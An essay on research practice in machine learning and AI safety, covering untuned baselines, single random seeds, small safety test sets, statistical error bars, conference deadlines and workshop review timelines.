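In practice, some settings are better than others, which usually makes the effect of neglecting a baseline worse. Henderson and colleagues found that changing the size of one network cut the average score of PPO, a popular algorithm, from 2,790 to 61 on a simulated hopping robot. A new method would easily have beaten the version that scored 61.

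A more recent example concerns optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. The standard one for language models is AdamW, and many papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned only the learning rate of an AdamW recipe that several of those papers had used as their baseline. This made AdamW train a small model up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size they tested. The new optimisers did help, but much of the claimed gain came from the weak baseline.

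Other teams can also inherit a weak baseline. The Well, a large collection of physics simulations, includes example results for several models, produced with little or no tuning and a 12-hour limit on each training run. Its creators said plainly that these were only illustrations, but later papers treated them as fully tuned benchmarks. Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, kept the 12-hour limit and modestly tuned one type of model. They beat both published versions of it on 15 of 17 tasks, and on four tasks cut the error by more than a factor of ten. When they allowed 36 hours on one dataset, the error fell by a further factor of 4.7. They trained each chosen configuration only once, so their smallest gains could be luck, though the tenfold ones surely aren't. This example shows how results produced under a time limit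 can become the standard that later methods have to beat, although the 12-hour limit had nothing to do with a conference.

If a team can't do both tuning and repeats, tuning should often come first. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) used nearly a million GPU-hours to study ten algorithms that learn behaviour from recorded data. Results varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% with outliers removed. Running a badly tuned baseline with five seeds therefore gives a precise estimate of its score at those settings, but doesn't show how well it could perform. Among the best quarter of settings, though, seeds mattered about as much as settings did, so repeats become more useful once a team has tuned its methods.

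Tuning also changed how the methods ranked. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, often ranks near the bottom in published comparisons, but Omi and colleagues found it closer to the middle on robot-control tasks after tuning. A version that copies only the better recordings came first on Atari games. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. Running 25 trials for each of its four methods on each of its three models would take the monitor team 600 GPU-days, more than five times its budget.

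### Choosing what to report after seeing the results

Besides choosing settings, a team decides which runs, datasets and measures to include in its nine pages, often after seeing the results.

Suppose a monitor is no better than its baseline. If its first run beats the baseline, the team writes up the result. If it loses, someone suspects a bug, changes a detail that turns out not to matter, and runs the monitor again, while the baseline keeps its single run. The monitor now has two chances to beat one score, so it wins two times in three instead of one in two. This happens without anyone cheating, because people naturally look harder for mistakes in results that disappoint them, and a team with three days left is unlikely to spend them rechecking a result it likes.

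Some selection is more deliberate. Henderson and colleagues noted that it was not uncommon for reinforcement learning papers to report only the best few of their runs. Choosing datasets can have a similar effect. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 12 from their 57 robot-control datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both of their measures 24% of the time. Since this happened by chance, a team that searched for a flattering set could probably find one. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses a related problem, the "winner's curse", in which a team tunes a system on the same test questions it uses for its reported results. The winning score may then not hold up on new questions.

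A later deadline improves the comparison only if the team uses the extra time for baselines and repeated runs. When runs differ only by chance, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. A team that spent three more months tuning only its own method would therefore end up with a larger false lead over its baselines.

### What researchers say about deadlines

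The evidence that dates cause these shortcuts is mostly testimony. The best-known comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who was on the NeurIPS advisory board and the ICLR board when he wrote *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* in 2020. He said that in the rush before a deadline "there is not enough time to check things properly". Students sometimes came to him two months before a deadline to ask for an idea they could finish by then. He thought the system encouraged authors to submit half-baked work and, if it was accepted, to move on to the next paper without fixing it.

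Lee had made a similar complaint two years earlier, arguing that submitting to conferences by default gives a project about three months. The main deadlines that year were 14, 15 and 23 weeks apart, and Lee conceded in a footnote that the gaps weren't exactly three months. Lee wrote that a team whose project is unfinished in the last week can rush it or wait for the next conference, and that the pressure to submit can lead researchers to neglect "critical experiments". Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a one-year moratorium on papers. VentureBeat reported that he thought it might encourage thinking without "sprinting" toward deadlines.

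Bengio supervised many students and helped run these conferences, so his account deserves some weight, but it is a general impression. He did not count how many papers lacked a check or how many checks would have changed a result. He also blamed competition, the growth of the field and students' fear that someone else would publish first, all of which would remain without deadlines. Lee suggested that conference dates might even make projects longer, because deep learning might be so competitive that researchers would otherwise publish as soon as they had a result. Lee thought this unlikely, given how many colleagues were still in the office past midnight. Both wanted authors to be able to submit to journals at any time of year.

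A survey that asked authors what they had cut, and why, would be better evidence. The closest is Varoquaux's *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, which asked authors how they ran their experiments. It drew replies from 36% of the NeurIPS authors and 49% of the ICLR authors. Studies typically gave about four results per model on each task, and around half used a different seed for each experiment. Almost half of the authors who tuned their models did so by hand, and teams usually trained fewer than 50 models while searching for good settings.

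Most authors said they had tuned their baselines too, which suggests that baselines are not routinely neglected. But "tuned" could mean two quick tries for the baseline and forty for the new method, and authors who had been careful may have been more willing to answer. The survey did not cover deadlines. Varoquaux thought the cost of computing was the most likely reason for the small numbers of runs.

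### Seeds and error bars over the years

Reinforcement learning has the longest record of such counts because its results vary so much between runs. Henderson and colleagues used five seeds or fewer, as did every paper they reviewed. Pineau, one of Henderson's co-authors, looked at 50 reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2018. Ninety per cent gave all the settings for the proposed method, but only 60% gave them for the baselines, and 5% tested whether their results were statistically significant. The 30-point gap is consistent with authors paying less attention to baselines, though it measures only what they reported. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) still described five or fewer runs as common.

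Many papers in at least one area still rely on a single run, though practice may have improved since then. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, found that 22 ran their method several times and analysed the variation, six did so partially, and 38 didn't discuss multiple runs. These papers come from a specialised area, so their numbers can't be compared with the 2018 ones to measure a trend.

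### When more time would not help

None of these counts compares work written for a deadline with work written without one. Technical reports on new language models come closest to a group without deadlines, because developers post them whenever they are ready. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) used language models to code a random sample of 40 such reports, and no human has checked the coding so far. Four of the 40 reports stated more than one training run or gave a spread across runs, but none of the 26 from 2024 onwards did. Developers reran the comparison models under one setup for only eight reports, and they copied at least some scores from other reports for 22.

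So researchers publish single runs and borrowed baselines even when they have no conference deadline. The obvious explanation is cost, because repeating the main training run of a large language model doubles the bill. Companies also race each other to release models, so these reports may have been rushed too. As Türkoğlu points out, a team that can't afford a second run can still write that it did only one, since that takes no computing.

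Ordinary papers cite cost too. *Bidirectional Representations Augmented Autoregressive Biological Sequence Generation* (2025), a biology paper, answers "no" on error bars in its checklist and explains that each main experiment was run once "due to cost consideration". *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which studies an interpretability tool, used three seeds for its shorter training runs but found this too expensive for runs five times as long. These explanations are plausible, but cost and time are hard to separate. The monitor team could run a second seed on eight GPUs in three days, so whether that seed is too expensive depends on whether the team has three days. Authors are also more likely to mention the price of computing in a checklist than to admit that they started late.

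The monitor budget gives a rough idea of where a deadline matters. Running 63 seeds for each of the team's four methods on three models would take 756 runs. At two GPU-days each, those runs would keep eight GPUs busy for 189 days, well beyond the 20 weeks between the two most distant deadlines, so moving the date by a month would not be enough. If each run took an hour on one GPU, the same eight GPUs would finish in about four days, and the team would have little excuse, in compute or time, for using a single seed. A fixed date probably does the most harm between these extremes, where another month would let a team run three or five seeds and tune its baselines a fair amount.

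Authors sometimes add the missing runs during the rebuttal. ICLR and ICML allow two weeks, which gives the monitor team another 112 GPU-days. Raising every method from one seed to five would take 96 GPU-days, or 12 days, leaving two days to analyse the results and write the reply. The extra seeds would improve the submitted paper, but the baseline would still be thin, because trying 25 settings for even one baseline on all three models would take 150 GPU-days.

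Reviewers can also ask for runs that add little. In the survey *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), about 33% of respondents agreed that open reviewing, in which anyone can read the reviews, pushes them into unnecessary extra analyses or experiments during the discussion, and about 29% disagreed. In written comments, 36 respondents said that ICLR's discussion phase was more stressful or more work than those of other conferences, and they mostly blamed its many rounds of replies, not its openness. Each minor experiment uses GPU-days that the team could have used to run another seed.

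## How common are these weaknesses in safety papers, and do they change the results?

No published audit appears to have counted how many safety papers use a single random seed, leave out error bars or compare a new method with an untuned baseline. Auditors have instead looked at related practices, such as whether anyone outside the team has checked the main result. Other researchers have repeated safety experiments to see how much the results change, and only some of the conclusions held up well.

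### What auditors have counted

The most relevant audit, reported in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), is still in progress. Navaie registered a plan to code at least 30 alignment papers and gave results for the first ten. Four were about training models on human preferences, three about testing models for unsafe behaviour, two about interpretability and one about robustness. Navaie coded them alone, looking for five practices.

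| Practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses limitations or remaining risk | 9 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Meets the marker for transparency | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Meets the marker for complete reporting | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 | 0–27.8% |

When none of n papers has a feature, the upper end of this kind of interval is z² / (n + z²), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For ten papers, that is 3.84 / 13.84, or 27.8%. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research.

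The arithmetic is right, but the marker is hard for any new paper to meet. A team can rarely cite a replication of a result it is just announcing, because nobody else has had the chance to try one. The marker also accepts an outside audit or an outside attempt to break the result. A team could arrange either before publishing, though few would have the money or time. Navaie has no comparison group, and an auditor might well find zero out of ten in most of machine learning. The nine out of ten for limitations is also less impressive than it looks, because any substantive discussion counted, which Navaie calls a deliberately low bar.

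Navaie also scored eight influential older papers from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles. All eight papers scored 0 for full reporting and for structured accounting of uncertainty. Navaie writes that scores for independent verification were also near zero in every research area, but the published averages are 0.75 or 1 in three of the four areas. A second person scored three of the papers and gave the same score as Navaie 83% of the time.

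Neither audit counts seeds or baselines. For error bars, the closest is a review of 210 safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 94% of the benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. They describe scores without confidence intervals as typical, but didn't count them. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail. An error bar for a share is easy to add, because its standard error is about

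√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n is the number of questions. This takes no extra runs, so even a team that finished its experiments on the last night has time to work it out.

Safety benchmarks may be no worse than others in their use of statistics. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark articles from six major machine learning and language-processing venues. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

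In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked at a different omission in interpretability papers, the assumptions behind causal claims. Researchers in this area often alter one component of a model, see the output change and conclude that the component causes the behaviour. This conclusion depends on assumptions, for example that no dormant part of the model became active in response. None of the ten papers in the first audit had a section setting out such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have shown the claim to be false, although three had a partial check.

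Two other people coded 30 papers, and Lin and Liu report that none of these had a dedicated section either. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they couldn't tell what sections the papers contained. The larger sample therefore adds little to the smaller one. Lin and Liu say that they chose the ten papers deliberately and that the counts aren't an estimate of how common the problem is.

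### Putting the same question to a model again

The seeds discussed so far fix random choices during training. A language model also makes random choices when it answers, because it usually picks each word from several likely candidates, and a *sampling seed* fixes those choices. "Five seeds" in a paper can refer to either kind. Repeating a test with new sampling seeds shows how much one trained model's answers vary, but to see whether the method would work a second time, researchers have to repeat the training with new seeds.

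In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) studied sampling seeds by giving 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, once for each combination of five seeds and four temperatures. Temperature sets how random the answers are, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next word. Another language model then classified each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

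For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a randomly chosen run agreed with the majority verdict across all 20 runs on 92.5% of requests. Agreement depended heavily on temperature. When Larsen held temperature fixed and compared single runs with the majority of five seeds, they agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are a better guide to practice than 92.5%, because an ordinary benchmark uses one temperature.

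A team testing at temperature 0 might conclude from the 98.7% figure that it needs to run each test only once. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*, a paper on how researchers evaluate the safety of language models, that most robustness tests use this setting but real chatbots usually don't. Temperature 0 makes scores repeatable by removing randomness that users will encounter.

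The error in a model's overall refusal rate should be smaller than the 7.5% disagreement, because some requests switch from refusal to compliance and others switch the other way, so the errors partly cancel. If requests vary independently, the number of refusals in one pass has a standard deviation of at most √(876 × 0.075), which is about 8 requests or 0.9 percentage points. On a benchmark with 100 requests, it is at most 2.7 points. One pass is therefore often good enough for a broad comparison between models, but it is poor evidence about any particular request.

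A single test is also poor evidence that a model *never* does something. A model that complies with a request one time in 20 will pass a single test 95% of the time and 20 tests in a row 36% of the time. Safety papers make claims about rare failures more often than most machine learning papers do, so repeated tests matter more in safety research.

Some of the instability comes from the judge, and some depends on how partial compliance is scored. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer word for word all five times to 154 of the requests, yet the judge gave mixed verdicts on nine of them. Across the four models, the verdict changed at least once in 20 runs for 24.9% of requests, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

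Larsen's models are small, and bigger ones may behave differently. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial model, GPT-5.3 Instant, on 401 multiple-choice questions from two bias and safety benchmarks. The researchers asked each question three times through the ChatGPT website and three times through OpenAI's programming interface, then repeated this with web search on. In the least consistent condition, the model changed its answer to 21% of the questions. Accuracy differed by only two or three points between the website and the programming interface, and web search lowered it by up to eight points.

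Neither study links single runs to deadlines, and a link seems unlikely for tests this simple because repeating them takes little time or compute. Larsen's 17,520 answers from one model come to fewer than nine million tokens (word pieces), which one modern GPU could probably generate in a few hours. A team can fit that into even a busy final week before a deadline. Tests in which an AI agent works on a task for hours take much more time and compute to repeat, so a deadline could plausibly matter for those.

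### Training the model again

Repeating the training costs more, and fewer safety papers seem to do it. The examples that exist give mixed results.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined what happens when someone trains a finished model further on new data, as companies do to adapt models to their needs. The model became more harmful in every case, whatever the seed, but the size of the change was less certain. In the most extreme example, a small Llama model trained on the same data with the same settings could get a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, partly because its answers also varied at random. A paper that used one run would have correctly concluded that further training weakens safety, but it could easily have ranked two training datasets 0.05 apart in the wrong order.

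*DACE* (2026), which introduces a safety training method, shows the same split within one paper. Its team trained models with the new method and a rival, using three seeds for each. The main safety advantages were roughly 10 to 100 times larger than the variation between seeds, so one run would have been enough to find them. On two other measures, how willingly the models answer harmless requests and how well they follow instructions, the methods differed by no more than seed noise, as the team acknowledges. With a single seed, it could have reported a winner on those measures too. The team repeated runs for only one of the paper's three models, and nearly all the other tables report single runs.

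*Not Just RLHF* (2026) studies whether models give in to wrong answers from other models. The tested model gave in 75.75%, 78% and 79.5% of the time across three seeds, which changed the wrong answers it saw. This variation is far too small to explain the gaps of about 15 and 30 points in the paper's main comparisons.

An interpretability experiment had the opposite outcome. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) looks for small groups of components that carry out a particular task inside a model. To show that a group is special, the experimenters disabled it and then, as a control, disabled a random group of the same size. They first chose the random group with one seed, and later tried eight more. On the model OLMo 1B, the control results had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the original seed's result was in the middle. On Pythia 1B, the control had shown a large effect, but the extra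 runs showed that this effect depended mostly on which components were randomly chosen.

The paper recommends at least five seeds when an effect is large or goes in an unexpected direction, and accepts one seed when the control behaves as expected. This saves computing, but teams end up rechecking surprising results and not convenient ones. The same uneven checking can make a method appear to beat a baseline when it doesn't.

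These cases can't show how often a second seed would overturn a safety result, because the teams chose to repeat their work, and a team whose result disappeared on the second run may not have published it. Most of the teams in these cases found that their main claim held.

Teams that don't repeat training give reasons other than time. *SHARD* (2026) states that the team didn't have the compute budget to retrain every model from several seeds. Instead, the team kept the trained models fixed and, for two of the seven, generated five new answers to each of 50 prompts. The results hardly changed, but this tests only the effect of sampling seeds, not whether the training would succeed again.

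Interpretability researchers may be unable to test a second training seed, because they usually study a model that someone else trained once. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) says that most models come without alternative training seeds, with exceptions such as the Pythia collection. A later deadline wouldn't help a team that studies a commercial model, since only the company could retrain it.

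### Small test sets and mismatched setups

Repeating a run doesn't help much if the test has too few questions or if each team runs it differently. Beyer and colleagues argue that both problems are common enough in language-model safety research to make some published results impossible to compare.

Widely used safety datasets contain about 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and teams often test on only some of the prompts. Beyer and colleagues cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. If a model fails on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its true failure rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. A second model that failed on 58% of the same number of prompts might be no worse.

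Beyer and colleagues used a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues as an example. That paper reported that OpenAI's o1 model was better than its rivals at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Beyer's team estimated the underlying counts from a chart and compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, automated judge (313 prompts) | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
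| Harmful requests, human judges (313 prompts) | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Harmless requests (250 prompts) | 92.8% | 88.8% | 0.12 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the models were really equal. Only the first row's p-value is below the usual 5% threshold. The nine-point lead on harmful requests shrank to two points when people did the judging, mostly because the automated judge had been harsher on Claude. Reliably detecting a four-point gap like the one on harmless requests would take about 816 prompts per model by the usual formula, more than three times as many as the dataset has.

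Beyer and colleagues accept the original paper's overall conclusion because Guan and colleagues also tested on larger private datasets. The check by Beyer and colleagues is also a little too strict, because it treats the two models' results as independent samples even though both models answered the same prompts. Comparing the results prompt by prompt would usually detect smaller differences.

Setup can matter more than sample size. Beyer and colleagues ran one standard automated attack against one model, Llama 3.1 8B, while changing details that papers often leave out, such as the formatting around the prompt and the model's numerical precision. The attack succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time in five reasonable versions, but only 47% of the time when they left out the system message (the developer's standing instructions to the model). In a test on an older model, mishandling a single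 invisible character cut the success rate from 91% to 63%. Because the code would still run without crashing, a team with that bug would conclude that the model was much safer than it is.

Each version ran on only 100 prompts, so part of the 14-point spread could be chance. With five independent samples of 100 from a model with a true rate of 77%, the highest and lowest would differ by about 10 points. Here all five versions used the same prompts, so chance should produce a smaller spread. The drops of about 30 points are too large for chance to explain.

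Differences between judges are also large. Beyer and colleagues had two popular automated judges score more than five million answers, and the gap between their results varied by up to about 25 points depending on the model and the attack. Two papers that use different judges could therefore rank the same models in opposite orders, even if the models' behaviour hasn't changed.

Results also vary with how people deploy a model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, were 1 to 38 points lower, depending on the model, when software split each task into pieces and combined the answers.

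Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Strong attacks can take hundreds of thousands of computing steps per prompt, so demanding larger datasets would shut out researchers with small budgets. Small tests are enough when an effect is large, and they let people try ideas quickly. For general ability tests, a carefully chosen set of 100 questions can approximate the score on more than 15,000. Other fields, such as image generation, have made rapid progress with flawed measures, and Beyer and colleagues see real advances in safety too.

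This argument works best for large effects. It doesn't help a reader choose between two defences that are four points apart. Beyer and colleagues also note that small, inconsistent tests make more work for the next team, which has to rerun every earlier method on its own selection of prompts before it can compare them.

They put most of the blame on computing costs, awkward software and the lack of academic credit for maintaining shared tools. But they note in an appendix that some attack runs in the comparison of judges didn't finish, partly "due to time constraints". The paper appeared at ICML, so the constraint may have been a submission deadline, though they don't say so. Navaie coded the audit's ten papers during the manuscript's revision period, which may be why there are only ten. Both papers call for more rigour, and these details are two of the most direct signs of time pressure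 in this literature.

### When a simple method does as well

The clearest examples of inadequate baselines in safety papers involve sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained to break a language model's internal activity into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and many seem to match recognisable ideas. Researchers hope to read these features to detect what a model is doing, or to turn them up and down to steer it.

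For a while, papers mostly compared new SAEs with older ones. In 2025 Wu, Arora and colleagues published *AxBench*, which compared SAEs with simpler methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. SAEs were not competitive at steering the models or at detecting whether a concept was present. For steering, asking the model in the prompt beat every other existing method they tried. For detection, one of the best methods subtracted the average internal activity on text without the concept from the average on text with it.

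Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar result the same year in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They trained classifiers on 113 datasets under conditions where SAEs ought to help, such as scarce data or mislabelled examples. SAEs did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve results. The team would also have reported that SAEs were useful for finding errors in datasets if they had not built a simple tool without one and got similar results.

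Later work partly vindicated the technique. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that earlier steering tests had often picked the wrong features. When they kept only the features that strongly affected the model's output, SAE steering improved two to three times and became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. So the critics' comparison had also been weak, this time on the SAE side, since a team trying to show that a method fails has little reason to tune it.

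Even the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds can depend on the size the researcher chooses for it. Lin and Liu describe work by Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

Deadlines are hard to blame for this episode. Anthropic published some of the most influential early SAE work on its own website, with no conference deadline to meet. *AxBench* and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues both appeared at ICML 2025, so the missing baselines came from papers written for a conference deadline. Enthusiasm for a new tool seems a better explanation for the omission than haste, because the baseline of prompting a model to behave differently takes minutes to run.

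### Safety work without a conference deadline

If deadlines cause these weaknesses, safety work written without a deadline should have fewer of them. No study appears to have tested this by comparing similar safety papers from conferences, journals and company websites. A few audits include work written with and without deadlines, but in very small numbers.

Of the ten papers Lin and Liu coded, two are reports that Anthropic published on its own site, one by Bricken and colleagues and one by Templeton and colleagues. Neither report stated its assumptions or included a test that could have shown its claim to be false. Both received the same codes as a NeurIPS 2023 paper by Conmy and colleagues. Six of the other seven papers scored better on stating assumptions or on checking them.

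The eight older papers that Navaie scored give mixed evidence on whether conference papers are weaker. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 scored zero for transparency, full reporting, independent verification and sharing of materials. Anthropic's 2021 interpretability report, published on its own site, scored 1 out of 2 for transparency, verification and sharing. That was slightly above the average for the four papers on learning from human preferences, most of which appeared at NeurIPS.

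Company documents are often harder to check than conference papers, for reasons unrelated to deadlines. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 index of how openly AI developers describe their models, on which the average score was 40 out of 100. It also discusses Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment. Outside groups ran their own evaluations, but Anthropic redacted key sections and relied substantially on internal methods. Secrecy can protect the public when a test involves dangerous knowledge, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find flaws in the test.

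Some company work may be better than anything in the proceedings, but outsiders can't tell. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those in industry said they based real decisions on internal tests, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. One interviewee from a university described building a mental health benchmark, which involved training sessions for the experts who labelled the data, long group discussions and several rounds of labelling. A team in a hurry could easily cut a round, and readers would have trouble noticing. That is a guess, since the interviews centred on disagreement between raters and on whether a benchmark reflects real use.

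Product launches may rush company reports too, so a better comparison would match safety papers from a journal without submission deadlines, such as TMLR, with conference papers on the same topics, and count the random seeds, error bars and tuned baselines in each. Patient authors may prefer journals, however, so any difference could still partly reflect who submits where.

### Proposed standards for safety claims

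Several groups want stricter evidence for safety claims than for ordinary results. Some of their proposals would take much more time than others, which affects whether authors could follow them under the current conference schedule.

The cheapest ask for better reporting of tests that teams have already run. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) offers a form for cases where testers tried to make a model misbehave and failed. It asks for the number of trials, the upper limit on the failure rate and the *effective* number of trials, which allows for prompts that resemble each other:

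effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If testers run 300 independent prompts with no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 1%. But if the prompts are really 30 ideas, each reworded ten times, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 prompts provide only about as much information as 81 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 4%. Companies already have the data needed for this calculation.

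Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS require each paper to list every claim that a highly capable model is safe enough, along with the materials needed to check it. Authors would publish the materials or, if release were too dangerous, show them privately to a panel or approved auditors. If authors could do neither, the claim could appear only as background and couldn't support a conclusion that the model is safe to release. The list might take an afternoon to write, but private review would need qualified people who could finish within the conference's timetable. The rule would also miss many academic papers because it mainly covers tests of dangerous abilities and models above a very high level of training compute. A study of refusals in small open models would probably fall outside it.

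Beyer and colleagues suggest that every benchmark come with a small official subset for development, and that authors use the full set for headline claims. They also want teams to report results from more than one judge and to check about 100 answers by hand, perhaps a day's work, whenever they introduce a new attack or defence. They want reviewers to reject papers that ignore such standards, and they want each subfield to have its own rules so that authors take them seriously.

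Navaie's code is the most demanding. It has eight principles, including registering hypotheses in advance and getting at least one independent team to try to break any major safety claim. Conferences or funders would choose by lottery which important claims to verify, so that a laboratory couldn't keep its strongest claims from being checked by presenting them as less important. Outside verification could take weeks or months, so a team that gets its main result ten days before the NeurIPS deadline would have to submit without it or wait for the next conference. Navaie calls the code a proposal that has not yet been validated, and suggests a trial in which one conference, funder or laboratory adopts it for some projects and compares them with others under existing rules.

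## Are workshops a low bar for safety papers?

A team that can't finish its checks before a main-track deadline can send what it has to a workshop. Workshops exist partly for this purpose. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, describes them as an informal place to discuss work in progress, and ICML wants its workshops to focus more on new ideas and open problems than the main conference does. A single-seed result or a missing baseline is therefore not a serious fault in a workshop paper. It becomes a problem when someone assumes that reviewers for a NeurIPS workshop examined the evidence as closely as main-track reviewers would have.

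### What workshop authors have to do

Workshop papers are often shorter than main-track papers, but they don't have to be. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) took papers of four or nine pages. A NeurIPS 2024 workshop on safe generative AI asked for four to eight pages, in either the NeurIPS or the ICLR template. The NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models (ResponsibleFM) allowed nine pages, as many as the NeurIPS main track.

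Workshop papers don't get many fewer reviews than main-track papers either. In their guidance for NeurIPS workshops, Zamzmi and colleagues tell organisers to recruit enough people that each paper gets three reviews and nobody reviews more than three papers. Organisers of the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop at ICML 2026 promised at least three reviewers per paper. ICLR collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 main track, or about four for each paper that survived desk rejection and a little over four per reviewer.

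The bigger differences come after the reviews are in. Main-track authors get a rebuttal, while some workshop organisers offer none. If a reviewer asks the monitor team for two more seeds, those organisers can only accept the paper without them or reject it. The Pluralistic Alignment organisers also told authors that they needn't fill in a checklist. The NeurIPS main-track checklist includes a question about error bars, so a team that skips it may never have to disclose that it ran each experiment only once.

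Workshop reviewers also work much faster. The table uses dates from two workshops, *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* at ICLR 2026 and *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), and the dates ICML and NeurIPS gave to all their workshops.

| Round | Papers due | Decisions due | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResponsibleFM, NeurIPS 2025 | 3 November 2025 | 7 November 2025 | 4 |
| ICML 2026 workshops in general | 24 April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | 21 |
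| Principled Design for Trustworthy AI, ICLR 2026 | 2 February 2026 | 28 February 2026 | 26 |
| NeurIPS 2026 workshops in general | 29 August 2026 | 29 September 2026 | 31 |
| Mechanistic Interpretability, ICML 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 35 |
| NeurIPS 2026 main track, for comparison | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 141 |

Four days is very little time to assign papers, read them and compare the results. The timing is also odd, because *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025* (Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou) had told every workshop to send out decisions by 22 September, six weeks before ResponsibleFM's papers were due. The other workshops in the table allowed three to five weeks, which is enough time to read three papers properly but not to rerun anyone's code.

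All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, and each workshop's organisers decide whether to post them online. Practice varies at other conferences. For example, the TRUST-AI workshop at the 2025 European Conference on AI (ECAI) published its accepted short papers in a proceedings series.

Organisers also differ on papers submitted elsewhere. In 2022, the organisers of one NeurIPS workshop required authors whose paper was also under review at the main conference to say so before the introduction, and to withdraw it from the workshop if the conference accepted it. ResponsibleFM's organisers allowed papers under review elsewhere if the other venue did too. The organisers of the ICML 2026 interpretability workshop welcomed unpublished work, papers under review at NeurIPS and papers already accepted at ICML.

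Zamzmi and colleagues say that work from the main NeurIPS conference should not appear in its workshops. NeurIPS announced its 2026 main-track decisions on 24 September, five days before the workshops had to announce theirs. If organisers enforced the rule, a paper under review at both could stay in the workshop only if the main track had rejected it. An accepted workshop paper may therefore be one that the main track has just rejected, or one that ICML's main-track reviewers had already approved.

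### Two days after the NeurIPS deadline

The interpretability workshop's deadline was 8 May 2026, two days after the full-paper deadline for NeurIPS and eight days after ICML's main-track decisions. Papers for the ICLR workshop on trustworthy AI were due on 2 February, five days after ICML's own deadline. A researcher could therefore submit to one conference and, within days, to a workshop at another.

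Two days is long enough to turn a leftover experiment into a short paper. The monitor team might take one that didn't fit into its nine pages, add an introduction and submit it without further checks. Nobody appears to have counted such papers. It was easier to upload the NeurIPS paper unchanged, which takes minutes and doesn't make the paper worse. The late deadline may even have prevented some rushed work. If a workshop had kept to ICML's suggested date in April, drafts would have been due while many of its authors were running their last NeurIPS experiments. The 8 May deadline gave teams whose results weren't ready for NeurIPS somewhere else to send them that week.

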